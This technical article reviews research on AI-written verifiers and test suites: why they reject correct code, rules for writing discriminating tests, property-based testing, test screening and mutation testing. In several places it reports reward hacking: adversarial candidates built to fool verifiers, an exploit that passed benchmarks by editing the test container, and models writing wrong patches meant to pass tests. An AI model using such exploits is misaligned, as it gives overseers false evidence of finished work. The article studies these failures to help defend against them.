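Yin and colleagues ran every verifier on 4,993 hidden candidates after a six-check audit of the tasks and labels. The 1,566 correct candidates consist of one reference solution per task, plus variants that change its presentation or reach the goal in another way. The 3,427 wrong ones include unfinished work, near misses, and 798 attacks meant to trick the verifier.

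The main comparison runs 19 models in the same harness, the software that manages a model's calls and tools. Normalized balanced accuracy ranged from 10.6 to 62.1, with GPT-6 Astra scoring highest. Every model was better at rejecting wrong candidates (TNR of 79.2% to 96.3%) than at accepting correct ones (TPR of 21.1% to 70.2%). Crashes and timeouts also count against a verifier, but every model gave an explicit FAIL to most of the correct candidates it didn't accept.

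The code tasks have a wider spread. The table shows seven of the 19 models.

| Model | TPR on code | TNR on code | Score on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 79.5 | 97.5 | 76.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.3 | 97.5 | 75.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.4 | 95.6 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.5 | 95.6 | 50.1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 11.2 | 98.7 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0 | 93.6 | −6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.3 | 69.9 | −25.9 |

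On code, the 19 models accepted an average of 40.2% of correct patches (TPR) and rejected an average of 90.6% of incorrect ones (TNR). Weaker models pull the average TPR down a lot, and the best two accepted almost four in five correct patches. Even so, if a good coding agent gets 90 of 100 patches right, about two-thirds of the patches rejected by a verifier with GPT-6 Astra's rates would be correct.

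Each model wrote only one scored verifier per task in each harness, and the code tasks are few, so the small gap between Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra means little. The harness also matters. Over all 222 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 54.0 to 66.2 in Claude Code, the best result of any configuration, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in Codex. The harnesses differ in their prompts, tools and reasoning settings, so it isn't clear what caused these changes. In a separate experiment, more reasoning effort changed GPT-6 Astra's overall score by less than 1.5 points.

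Even with access to a reference implementation, the agents that Zhong and colleagues tested rejected correct programs on up to 27% of tasks.

### Most false rejections come from verifiers that reject everything

The 67% TPR in *VerifierBench* mostly reflects about a third of the verifiers rejecting every correct candidate, rather than a typical verifier rejecting a third of them. In Yin and colleagues' detailed records for nine models, 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections came from verifiers that returned FAIL for every candidate of their task, correct or wrong.

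In the separate experiment with GPT-6 Astra, 70 of the model's 222 verifiers rejected everything when it used high reasoning effort in the standard harness. Over all the tasks, the TPR was 66.8% and the TNR was 92.7%. Without those 70 verifiers, the figures work out to about 98% and 89%. The remaining verifiers therefore rarely rejected correct work, and false acceptance was the larger problem.

The way Yin and colleagues made the candidates probably makes the pattern look sharper than it would be in practice. Of the 1,344 correct variants, 840 differ only in presentation, so a check will often give them the same verdict as the reference solution. The code tasks also have only about four correct candidates each. If more candidates differed as much as A and B do, more verifiers would probably accept some correct work and reject the rest.

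### What the verifiers wrongly demanded

To find out why verifiers rejected correct work, Yin and colleagues read the code of selected verifiers written by GPT-6 Astra. In 16 verifiers, for 12 tasks, they traced the rejections to a condition that wasn't in the task. They picked these cases to explain failures, so they can't be used to estimate how common each cause is.

**Forbidden file names.** One task was to fix how Django builds certain database queries. The verifier rejected any patch that changed a file called `__init__.py`, `conftest.py` or `sitecustomize.py`. The rule was presumably meant to prevent cheating, since a patch could use the last two to change how tests run. But Django keeps ordinary code in `__init__.py` files, and all four correct patches changed one, so the verifier rejected them without running them.

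In another harness, the same model wrote a verifier for this task that protected the test files, allowed changes to the source, and ran the code. It accepted all four correct candidates. Both verifiers rejected all ten wrong ones, so the broader ban caught no additional wrong candidates in this set.

Two verifiers for Matplotlib, a plotting library, had a similar flaw. They allowed changes to the library's main folder but not to a neighbouring folder that holds the 3D plotting code, which the correct candidates had changed.

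**Incomplete lists.** Three verifiers rejected correct work because of an incomplete list. One was the verifier described earlier, whose list of office items left out headphones. Another, in a banking task, had a list of allowed tools, intended to catch unrelated changes to the customer's account. The list left out a tool that looks up past disputes and can't change anything. All nine correct candidates used that tool, so the verifier rejected them all.

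Some of the 16 verifiers accepted only one way of writing a value, such as a standard code for a currency. A clearer example is a verifier that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for a task about cancelling restaurant bookings. It received each candidate's calls both as structured data and as the original text. It checked the structured data, but also required the text to be valid JSON. All seven correct candidates had written their calls in Python style, so the verifier rejected them. In a different harness, the same model wrote a verifier that relied on the structured data and accepted all seven. Both versions rejected all 20 wrong candidates.

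In another Django task, much like the `_is_last` example, four verifiers required an old internal function, `trim_docstring`, to remain available, although the reference repair had replaced it with a function from Python's standard library. The four verifiers made 16 rejections in total. Yin and colleagues left this case out of their count because the task doesn't make clear whether other code might still need the old function.

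### Why the agents' own tests missed the problem

Before submitting a verifier, an agent can try it on candidates it writes itself. The agents behind all 16 verifiers did this, but their trials failed in two ways to expose the unjustified conditions.

For eight of the verifiers, the agents tried only solutions that the condition already allowed, which Yin and colleagues call confirmatory self-testing. In the Django query task, the agent's own correct patch changed `query.py`. The agent repaired several faults in how its verifier applied patches, until the verifier accepted the correct patch and rejected the wrong ones. None of the trial patches changed an `__init__.py` file, so none triggered the ban.

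Extra trials with wrong patches wouldn't have exposed the fault. If a wrong patch changes `__init__.py`, the verifier rejects it, and that looks like a success. Similarly, the suite with the `_is_last` test would give the right verdict on A, on a copy of A with renamed variables, and on C, D and E. It would give a wrong verdict only on a correct candidate that lacks the helper, such as B.

For the other eight verifiers, the agent never saw a correct candidate pass. Some trials failed because the agent had used up its allowance for running code. Each agent wrote in its final message that it hadn't finished checking, but submitted the verifier anyway. During evaluation, these eight verifiers rejected all 72 correct candidates without running anything in the task environment.

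An online shop task shows how much one real run can help. The verifier had to compare the shop's database after an exchange with the state that a correct exchange would produce. In one harness, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't run code locally, so it called its trial cases "reasoned, since local exec is blocked". Its verifier depended on replaying an exchange that the model had never carried out, and it rejected all nine correct candidates. In Claude Code, the same model made the exchange, saved the resulting state and used it in the comparison. That verifier accepted all nine, and both verifiers rejected all eight wrong candidates.

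A model's tests can reject correct code that the same model wrote. In *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) asked two models for short Python functions, each with at least three tests written in the same response. They kept a function only if it passed its own tests and met a few rules about form. This discarded 14 to 43 correct functions per 128 attempts, depending on the model and problem set.

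Many of the correct functions discarded for one model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, were rejected because its tests imported them from a module such as `solution` or `your_module`, though the prompt hadn't named any module. When Usami and colleagues supplied modules under the names that the tests expected, without changing the code or the expected results, the number of discarded correct functions fell from 43 to 23 in one set of problems and from 34 to 20 in the other.

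### A strict test isn't necessarily a good one

The keyword-level tests in the previous section erred mostly by accepting wrong work, while the verifiers in *VerifierBench* erred mostly by rejecting correct work. The same string search can cause either error, depending on how the test combines it with other checks. The table uses the earlier test that searches the source for `except ConnectionError` and `range(attempts`.

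| A candidate must pass | Accepts | TPR | TNR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seven behavioural checks | A, B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The string search | A, C, D, E | 50 | 0 | −50 |
| Both | A | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Either | A, B, C, D, E | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Used alone, the search makes both kinds of error. If work must pass both the search and good behavioural checks, the search can't let wrong work through, but it still rejects B. If passing either is enough, as with the verifier that accepted either a database record or the word "verify", any work that contains the right words passes.

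When a pytest suite accepts work only if every test passes, adding a test can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse. The true negative rate (TNR), the share of incorrect work that the suite rejects, therefore can't fall as tests are added, however bad those tests are.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) shows both effects on 257 programming problems. With generated tests added, an average of 2.11% of wrong solutions passed, down from 8.27%, and the share didn't rise on any problem. But on 134 of the problems, the larger suites also rejected some solutions that had been labelled correct. A few of these had been mislabelled, which a manual check confirmed for one problem. The researchers later removed some other problems because the new tests were too strict.

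So a high rate of rejecting wrong work (TNR) is not enough to show that a model writes good tests. In the table of code results, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro has the highest TNR of the 19 models but accepts only about one correct patch in nine. Resistance to cheating is not enough either, since 17 of the models accepted none of the attacks on code tasks, and their scores ranged from −25.9 to 76.9.

A test can also reject an incorrect program for the wrong reason. A test of `fetch_with_retry` that required zero calls would reject C, D and E, so it would get a perfect score on a count of rejected wrong candidates. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026) gives a test credit for catching a faulty program only if the test's expected output is right, because a false assertion could otherwise "manufacture an apparent kill".

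That rule wouldn't catch the `_is_last` test, because the test's expected result for A is right. Liang and colleagues recommend reporting how many correct programs a suite rejects alongside how many faulty ones it detects. They also recommend including correct programs that use other algorithms or make other permitted choices about their output. For the retry function, the correct programs would need to include at least one like B.

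## Rules that make a generated suite discriminate

Because a candidate must pass every test, only adding or removing tests trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, a team has to change what each test checks. The eight rules below are instructions for the test writer. A model can follow each rule exactly and still write a useless test, so each includes a loophole to watch for. The examples reuse `FakeCall` and `always_down` from the earlier test file.

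### Eight rules and their loopholes

**1. Execute the candidate.** This stops a file from passing because it contains the right words. The loophole is to call the function and ignore what happens:

```python
def test_runs():
    with suppress(Exception):
        fetch_with_retry(always_down())
```

All five candidates pass. Banik and colleagues mention another version, a suite that mocks the module it is meant to test. The test must therefore run the real code and assert something about the result.

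**2. Tie each test to a numbered criterion.** pytest allows custom marks, so a test can carry its criterion's number:

```python
@pytest.mark.criterion(2)
def test_stays_within_the_limit(attempts): ...
```

A short script can then list criteria with no test, which are gaps, and tests with no criterion, which may be over-specified. But the number only identifies which criterion a test concerns. The `_is_last` test could be numbered 4, because it concerns criterion 4, and it would still reject candidate B.

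**3. Include a boundary or violating case for each criterion.** If the first call succeeds, all five candidates behave correctly. A boundary case goes to the edge of what the criterion covers, and a violating case gives the program an opportunity to break it:

```python
FakeCall(ConnectionError(), ConnectionError(), "page")  # last of 3 calls
FakeCall(ValueError(), "page")                          # must not retry
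```

Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, trained a small model to write tests and at first rewarded each passing test in proportion to its branch coverage, the share of the program's branches that it ran. The model favoured ordinary cases and overlooked many boundary conditions. They changed the reward to

reward = (e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1)

where *c* is the coverage from 0 to 1 and α controls the steepness. With α at 3, for example, going from 90% to full coverage adds 0.27 to the reward instead of 0.1, so the last, hardest branches are worth more. They report that the model then put more effort into code that is hard to reach. A team that only prompts a model can ask for the boundary case directly. The loophole is to pick an edge that the criterion excludes, such as `attempts=0`.

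**4. Use several inputs with different answers.** Otherwise a program that always gives the same answer can pass, like the placeholder that located all damage at the centre of the plate. The earlier suite has a related gap because its fake calls only ever return non-empty strings. A candidate that checks `if result:` before returning would treat an empty page as a failure, and would still pass all seven checks. This test catches it:

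```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("page", ["text", "", None])
def test_returns_what_call_returned(page):
    call = FakeCall(ConnectionError(), page)
    assert fetch_with_retry(call, attempts=2) == page
```

Several inputs don't help if they share an answer. A leap-year function that always returns false will pass on 2021, 2022 and 2023.

**5. Take expected values from the requirement.** Criterion 4 asks for the last error, so the test compares the result with the last error that it supplied:

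```python
assert caught.value is call.used[-1]
```

When the requirement doesn't specify the expected value, a model writing tests may guess it. Zhang and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to find the positions of an unnamed feature in six protein sequences. One model's verifier inferred an answer from a pattern in the training examples and required an exact match. Another model's verifier contained guessed answers for all six sequences. Both rejected the only correct candidate. Verifiers from *Veritas*, Zhang and colleagues' own system, accepted it because they checked only the format and the type of residue at each position. They would also accept many wrong answers in the right format, so a verifier like this should report that it hasn't checked whether the positions are correct.

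**6. Compare as loosely as the requirement allows.** This prevents false rejections. Criterion 4 specifies no message, so its test doesn't check for one:

```python
with pytest.raises(ConnectionError):    # no match="..."
    fetch_with_retry(always_down())
```

*Veritas* includes a similar rule, to use the weakest comparison that "still separates correct from wrong solutions". That condition matters because the rule's suggested replacements for exact equality include containment and type checks, which are also common in keyword-level tests. Before loosening an assertion, the writer should name a wrong candidate that the looser version still rejects (candidate D for the test above).

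**7. Fix time, randomness, files and the network.** This keeps the verdict the same from run to run. A fixture marked `autouse` applies to every test without being named:

```python
@pytest.fixture(autouse=True)
def sealed(monkeypatch, tmp_path):
    random.seed(0)
    monkeypatch.chdir(tmp_path)
    monkeypatch.setattr("socket.socket.connect",
                        lambda *args: pytest.fail("used the network"))
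```

The fixture seeds Python's random number generator, moves the test to an empty directory and fails any test that tries to open a network connection. If the blocked connection raised a `ConnectionError` instead, the retry function would catch it and try again, which could hide the problem. To control time, the test can pass in its own `sleep` function, as the earlier test of waits does. The rule still allows a test to replace so much of the project that the behaviour under test never runs.

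**8. Count skipped and missing tests as failures.** pytest can run a function at the end of a session that changes the exit code unless the expected number of checks passed:

```python
# conftest.py
def pytest_sessionfinish(session):
    report = session.config.pluginmanager.get_plugin("terminalreporter")
    if len(report.stats.get("passed", [])) != 7:
        session.exitstatus = 1
```

A test passes if it is empty or if its only assertion is inside an `if` whose condition is never true. The candidate also mustn't be able to edit the test file. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any task. The official verifiers ran their tests in a container that the agent or its patch could modify, and accepted the output as valid.

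### Ten tests with a docstring each

The prompt that Han and colleagues used also requires at least ten tests per task, each with a docstring. These requirements are popular because a script can check them quickly.

A minimum number of tests is meant to make the suite cover more behavior, and models do sometimes stop too early. For *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted 365 bugs into 40 Python libraries and divided them into 100 problems. When the prompt only asked for a test that fails, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a median of two test functions per problem. It found at least one bug in 97% of the problems but every bug in only 12%. A fuller prompt raised the share of bugs it found from 39% to 81%.

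That fuller prompt asked for at least five test functions, but the number doesn't seem to have mattered for Opus 4.8. The model did equally well when Jing and colleagues removed the number, the template and the list of rules to look for. They think the likely cause of its performance was the instruction to cover the whole specification. Qwen 3.6 Plus did gain 6.7 points from the removed parts, though the experiment can't show which part helped. Asking for a test of every criterion is therefore a more direct way to get breadth than asking for ten tests.

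Having many tests doesn't ensure that a suite can tell correct code from faulty code. Ten tests of `fetch_with_retry` could each raise one `ConnectionError` and then return a different page, and candidates C and D would pass all ten.

*Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents that looked for bugs in 25 applications. One started from the requirements and wrote 566 tests, which exposed 126 likely bugs. The other worked from the code alone and wrote 1,384 tests, which exposed 113. A reviewing model linked 34% of the first agent's tests to a bug, but only 13% of the second's. The comparison shows that a much larger suite can expose slightly fewer likely bugs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using the requirements, because the first agent's prompt also asked for a few high-impact tests.

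Small sets of checks can also work well outside ordinary test suites. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) had models write Python checks of other models' answers, then searched for better sets of checks using answers already labelled right or wrong. On a function-calling benchmark, this raised the F1 score of GPT-5.4's checks, which measures agreement with the labels, from 30.1 to 85.1 out of 100. No final set had more than six functions, partly because the search penalised size. On coding problems, somewhat larger sets often did better. The first drafts contained many checks that only looked for required content, and the search reduced their number.

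A high minimum number of tests can even make verdicts worse. If each test independently had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct candidate, a suite of five tests would reject it 23% of the time, and a suite of ten 40% of the time.

Docstrings let a reader trace each test to the criterion it is meant to check. A reviewer can compare "Criterion 2: there are at most `attempts` calls" with the assertion below it, and a failure report becomes easier to read. But pytest doesn't compare the docstring with the code, so the two can disagree. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) describes a pandas test whose only comment is an exact copy of the one on the test above it. It also describes a test written to guard a deprecation warning that would still pass if someone deleted the warning.

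### Veritas: rules for the model that writes the verifier

*Veritas*, which supplied several of the earlier examples, measures how much such instructions help. It adds three things to the coding agent OpenCode:

- An **evidence header** lists what the verifier will be able to see when it judges a candidate. For a code task, that is the patched repository. If none of this evidence can show whether the candidate meets a requirement, the agent must leave the requirement unchecked instead of inventing a test for it.
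- A **rule library** holds 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking that a task may leave unstated. The agent searches it only when the verifier will see a record of the candidate's actions and messages, so it plays no part in code tasks.
- Nine **authoring principles** apply to every task.

In short form, the principles are:

1. Work out what should happen from the task alone, without a remembered solution.
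2. Judge observable results and leave the implementation open.
3. Fail work that is missing, wrong, partial or faked.
4. Pass correct work even if its wording, order or format differs.
5. Never write a verifier that always gives the same verdict, or hide a failed check in a `try` block.
6. Don't use the network or look for official tests and fixes.
7. Tolerate malformed input, and always deliver a file.
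8. Use the weakest comparison that still separates right from wrong.
9. Before finishing, check that the file is in the right place, loads, and has the required function.

Principles 3 and 4 are in tension, and principle 8 is meant to satisfy both. Principles 7 and 9 concern whether a working verifier exists, and principles 1 and 6 concern where its answers come from.

### Measuring agreement

Zhang and colleagues scored the verifiers by comparing their verdicts with those of each benchmark's official verifier, after removing tasks and candidates on which the official one proved unreliable. Two verifiers that both pass most candidates will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

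κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of candidates on which the two agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If one passes a fraction p_V of the candidates and the other a fraction p_L, then

p_e = p_V × p_L + (1 − p_V) × (1 − p_L)

The earlier verifier that expects an error but ignores the number of calls accepts A, B, C and E, but only A and B are correct. It is right about three of the five candidates, so p_o is 0.6. It passes 80% of the candidates and 40% are correct, so p_e is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. Kappa is therefore 0.16 / 0.56, or about 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement at chance level.

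The figures below use a stricter version that counts a missing verdict as wrong. Every system used the GLM-5.2 model. The seven plain harnesses received the task and the required file format but none of the three additions.

| Benchmark | Tasks | *Veritas* | Best plain harness | Worst plain harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 58 | 0.787 | 0.726 (Claude Code) | 0.164 (Gemini CLI) |
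| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.720 | 0.693 (pi) | 0.396 (Gemini CLI) |
| Terminal-Bench | 33 | 0.465 | 0.387 (Codex) | −0.043 (Terminus 2) |
| TB-Science | 39 | 0.548 | 0.474 (OpenCode) | −0.201 (pi) |

*Veritas* came first on all four benchmarks, including the last two, which Zhang and colleagues added after they had finished designing it. Some of the leads are small, though. On τ²-bench, it beat Claude Code by 0.061, less than the 0.083 difference between two runs of plain Claude Code. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, plain Codex did better than *Veritas* on all three benchmarks where they could be compared. On Terminal-Bench, the verifiers from *Veritas* accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, so false rejections were still common despite the principles.

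### What happens without the principles

Zhang and colleagues then removed one addition at a time.

| Removed from *Veritas* | τ²-bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.787 | 0.741 |
| Evidence header | 0.726 | 0.579 |
| Rule library | 0.472 | not used |
| Authoring principles | 0.250 | 0.709 |
| All three (plain OpenCode) | 0.563 | 0.678 |

On τ²-bench, removing the principles cut agreement from 0.787 to 0.250, well below the score of the agent with no additions. The agent still had the evidence header and thousands of rules, so it wrote more assertions, and these wrongly rejected more candidates. Giving a test writer more information can therefore make its tests worse unless it is also told how strictly to apply that information.

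On SWE-bench Verified, removing the principles lowered the score by only 0.032. Two runs of the full system scored 0.720 and 0.741, so a difference of this size could be partly chance. Such rules may matter more for code than this result suggests, because every version of the system, including plain OpenCode, also received a manual for this benchmark that already contained many of them, such as testing observable behaviour and not checking private attributes or hiding failures. In addition, the only correct candidate for each task was the reference patch, so the experiment couldn't show whether a verifier would reject a valid alternative like B.

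Removing the evidence header had a larger effect on SWE-bench Verified, mainly because more verifiers failed to produce a verdict. The number of candidates without a verdict rose from 15 to 46, while agreement on the rest barely changed.

These experiments test the principles as a group. Zhang and colleagues did try changes to the system one at a time over 32 rounds, and kept four. Two of those became principles 8 and 9, but the team accepted both without a significance test or a repeat run.

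### Stating a rule once and trying many inputs

Several of the eight rules ask for more inputs, and a person or model has to think of each one. A property-based test instead states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a library generates the inputs. In Python, the usual library is Hypothesis. This test covers any number of failures from 0 to 8 and any limit from 1 to 8:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

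@given(failures=st.integers(0, 8), attempts=st.integers(1, 8))
def test_retries_until_success_or_limit(failures, attempts):
    errors = [ConnectionError() for _ in range(failures)]
    call = FakeCall(*errors, "page", "extra")
    if failures < attempts:
        assert fetch_with_retry(call, attempts) == "page"
    else:
        with pytest.raises(ConnectionError) as caught:
            fetch_with_retry(call, attempts)
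        assert caught.value is call.used[-1]
    assert len(call.used) == min(failures + 1, attempts)
```

The last line follows from the first two criteria. The function must retry after each `ConnectionError`, so it makes one more call than there are failures, unless it reaches the limit first. A and B pass, while C, D and E fail.

When Hypothesis finds a failing input, it looks for a simpler one that also fails. For C, the simpler input is one failure with a limit of one. C then makes a second call and returns the page instead of raising the error. The inputs can vary between runs by default, but adding `@settings(derandomize=True)` makes Hypothesis try the same inputs each time, as rule 7 requires.

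Shukla and colleagues cite a study of 40 Python projects in which each property-based test caught about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test. In one of their own examples, an agent testing a photo-sharing application took from the requirements the rule that following a public account takes effect immediately. It tested the rule from six starting points, such as after an earlier block or a declined request. The rule held in five cases but failed in the sixth, because a request sent while the account was private stayed pending after the account became public.

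The property still has to come from the requirement. In a chat application, the same permission rule was implemented in both the flag that controlled whether to show a "kick" button and the code that removed the member. The agent that worked from the code alone tested only that the two agreed. It found that they didn't, but suggested changing the correct one. The agent that had read the requirements fixed the incorrect one.

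Property-based tests can also miss a bug if they never generate the inputs that trigger it. Hypothesis's `assume` function discards inputs the test shouldn't cover. If the test above began with `assume(failures < attempts)`, it would never reach the case where every call fails, and C and D would pass. Jing and colleagues sampled cases where a model's tests failed to find a bug. In 31% of the sampled failures with property-based tests, the model had used `assume` to exclude the inputs that triggered the bug, and in another 31% it had generated values from the wrong range. With ordinary tests, 59% of the sampled failures had a wrong expected value, and 32% used a few specific inputs that missed the bug.

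In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) applied the method to ten large programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the 136 that didn't duplicate someone else's report. The method worked less well on programs that exposed little of their internal state.

### Screening the test file automatically

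A script can check some of these rules before anyone runs the tests. Python's `ast` module turns source code into a syntax tree, a structure in which function calls are separate from comments and strings. This script flags tests that read a file and tests that never call the function under test:

```python
import ast
from pathlib import Path

READERS = {"open", "read_text", "read_bytes", "getsource"}

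def screen(test_file, target):
    for test in ast.walk(ast.parse(Path(test_file).read_text())):
        if not isinstance(test, ast.FunctionDef):
            continue
        if not test.name.startswith("test_"):
            continue
        calls = {getattr(node.func, "attr", getattr(node.func, "id", None))
                 for node in ast.walk(test) if isinstance(node, ast.Call)}
        if calls & READERS:
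            print(test.name, "reads a file")
        if target not in calls:
            print(test.name, "never calls", target)
```

Running `screen("test_fetcher.py", "fetch_with_retry")` on the earlier behavioural suite prints nothing. The script flags two of the five keyword-level tests described earlier, the one that searches the source for strings and the one that checks for a file and a function name. It misses the other three because they call the function, even though they then check only for a printed word, any result except `None`, or a call to a mock. It also misses wrong expected values, calls in code that never runs, and the `_is_last` test.

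It sometimes flags good tests, such as a test of a settings file, which has to read the file, or a test that calls the function through a helper or runs the whole program as a separate process. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look or a rewrite, not automatic deletion.

A longer list of patterns catches more. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild programs from scratch, has rules that flag tests with:

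- no assertions, or one that is always true, such as `assert X or True`;
- a check only that the program's exit code was 0;
- an `except` block that swallows failures;
- an `if` that contains an assertion but has no `else`, so the test passes whenever the condition is false;
- assertions only inside a loop, with no earlier check that the list has anything in it.

The first rule matters because models often inspect results without testing them. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), the test files of all five models contained fewer assertions than statements that displayed values. A printed value can help an agent understand a program, but it can't make a pytest test fail.

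Rules written for one kind of program can be wrong for another. *ProgramBench* flags tests that check only lengths, which makes sense if the length is a crude stand-in for a program's output. But in the retry suite, the length of `call.used` is the number of calls, which criterion 2 limits. The rules would also flag the property-based test above because both branches of its `if` contain assertions.

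Screening tests is most useful while the model can still respond to the results. *FlyCatcher* (2026), which generates checks for Java programs, examines each check before running it. If a check handles methods that don't belong to the program under test, FlyCatcher sends the model an error message explaining the problem.

A team can also measure coverage to see whether the tests reach the candidate's code. This handles helpers and dead code better than reading the test file. But a coverage tool can record lines as executed even when the test then fails on a wrong assertion. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) therefore points out that coverage alone doesn't show whether a test's expectations match the reference implementation.

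## Checking the suite before it judges anything

A team can learn how a suite judges by running it on programs whose correctness it already knows. Suppose the repository already contains `fetch_with_retry`, but in a version that calls once and never retries:

```python
def fetch_with_retry(call, attempts=3):
    return call()
```

The task is to add the retries. The reference solution is the version of Candidate A with the helper `_is_last`. The table shows three suites in six runs. The suites are the seven behavioural checks, the search for the strings `except ConnectionError` and `range(attempts`, and the seven checks plus the `_is_last` test.

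| Run the suite on | It should | Seven checks | String search | Seven checks and `_is_last` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The untouched repository | fail | fails | fails | fails |
| 2. The reference solution, A | pass | passes | passes | passes |
| 3. A stub with the right words, E | fail | fails | **passes** | fails |
| 4. Mutants, here C and D | fail | fails | **passes** | fails |
| 5. A valid alternative, B | pass | passes | **fails** | **fails** |
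| 6. All of these again, from a clean state | not change | no change | no change | no change |

The string-search suite and the over-specified suite both pass the first two steps. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) points out that collections of training tasks usually include only those two checks. Step 3 exposes the string search, which accepts a function that has the right words in a comment. The over-specified suite gets as far as step 5.

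In *TestPrism*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much those two steps miss. They had coding agents write tests for 300 tasks, then ran each suite on the original program, the reference solution, four valid alternatives and five wrong candidates. Claude Fable 5.1 did best. Its tests failed on the original program and passed on the reference for 59.67% of the tasks, but they also judged the other nine programs correctly for only 28.00% of the tasks. A program counted as valid if it passed the source benchmark's own tests, so some of the labels may be wrong.

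### The untouched repository

Only two of the seven behavioural checks fail in step 1, the one for retrying and the one for the first success. The other five pass because a function that makes only one call already stays within the limit, doesn't retry after a `ValueError` or a `TimeoutError`, and lets the last error propagate.

*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, treats a test that passes without the patch as contributing nothing to verification. That is too strict for this suite, because the two checks of the limit pass without the patch but are the only tests that candidate C fails. It is better to write down in advance which tests cover new behaviour and require those to fail in step 1. The rest check for things the program must not do, and they have to catch mutants in step 4.

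The reason for a failure matters too. If `fetcher.py` didn't exist yet, the import would fail and pytest would stop before reaching any assertion, so a worthless test would fail in the same way as a careful one. Adding an empty function with the right signature avoids this. *Before You Scale AI-Written Testing*, a blog post from a test-management vendor, recommends recording which assertion should fail and why, since a timeout or a missing dependency also makes the run fail. Someone who reads the failures may even catch the over-specified test at this stage, because it fails on a missing module attribute, `_is_last`, that none of the criteria mention.

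### The reference solution

Generated tests often fail step 2. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tried to repair 11 tasks from SWE-bench Verified whose tests had scored poorly in an audit. A model wrote extra tests to reject wrong patches that had been passing. A model judge then read each new test and gave three opinions on whether it would catch its target, with the majority deciding. By the judge's verdicts, 10 of the 11 tasks were repaired.

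Rajan then ran 8 of the 24 tests that the judge had endorsed. One worked as intended. Six failed on the reference solution itself, and pytest couldn't collect the last one. The judge had missed several kinds of mistake:

- One test used a class under a name that the test file hadn't imported.
- One expected a parameter to default to `None`, though it has no default.
- One expected Django's `escape()` function to turn HTML entities back into characters, which is the opposite of what it does.
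- One passed the same argument twice, which raises a `TypeError`.

The judge correctly identified what each test would check if it ran, but missed that the test wouldn't run or that its expected result was wrong.

Rajan added a gate that runs every new test on the reference solution before the judge sees it. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed. With the gate applied to the first batch of tests, only 3 of the 11 tasks were repaired. When the model could try again after a rejection, the number rose to 9, and a plain request for more tests worked as well as a prompt that asked for different properties. Rajan used Claude Sonnet 4, an old model, on tasks from two projects. A current model will probably produce fewer broken tests, but the gate is still worth having because it takes only one run per test. Rajan left the judge to decide whether a test catches the wrong patch, although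 a second run, on that patch, would have answered this.

When a test fails on the reference, it is safer to go back to the criterion than to change the expected value until the test passes, since the reference itself may be wrong. The prompt in *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project that strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, tells the model to adjust inputs or expected outputs until the test passes, and to keep the new tests general. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the project's researchers then inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests tied to the reference patch, which they revised or removed.

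### Stubs and mutants

A stub for step 3 takes a minute to write. It needs the right file name, function name and signature, with the likely keywords in comments and no working code. A model can make more determined attempts to pass the suite with wrong code. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write wrong patches designed to pass the existing tests of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It succeeded on 9 tasks at the first attempt and on 5 more after seeing why earlier patches had failed. The whole audit cost about six dollars in model fees.

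Stubs are crude, so a suite that rejects them may still miss subtle faults. Mutation testing looks for those. A tool such as mutmut, for Python, makes many mutants of a correct program and runs the suite on each. If a test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. The mutation score is the fraction killed:

mutation score = mutants killed / mutants made

Here are six mutants of candidate A in its original form, without the helper:

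| Change | Effect | Seven checks |
|---|---|---|
| `attempts=3` to `attempts=4` | One extra call by default | survives |
| `range(attempts)` to `range(attempts + 1)` | None, for permitted values | survives |
| `attempts - 1` to `attempts - 2` | Gives up one call early | killed |
| `==` to `!=` | With three attempts, gives up after the first error | killed |
| `ConnectionError` to `OSError` | Also retries after a timeout | killed |
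| `raise` to `pass` | Suppresses the last error, like D | killed |

The score is 4 out of 6, or 67%, but the two survivors are more useful than the number. The first one is the gap noted earlier, that no test calls the function without a value for `attempts`. This test closes it:

```python
def test_makes_three_calls_by_default():
    call = always_down()
    with suppress(ConnectionError):
        fetch_with_retry(call)
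    assert len(call.used) == 3
```

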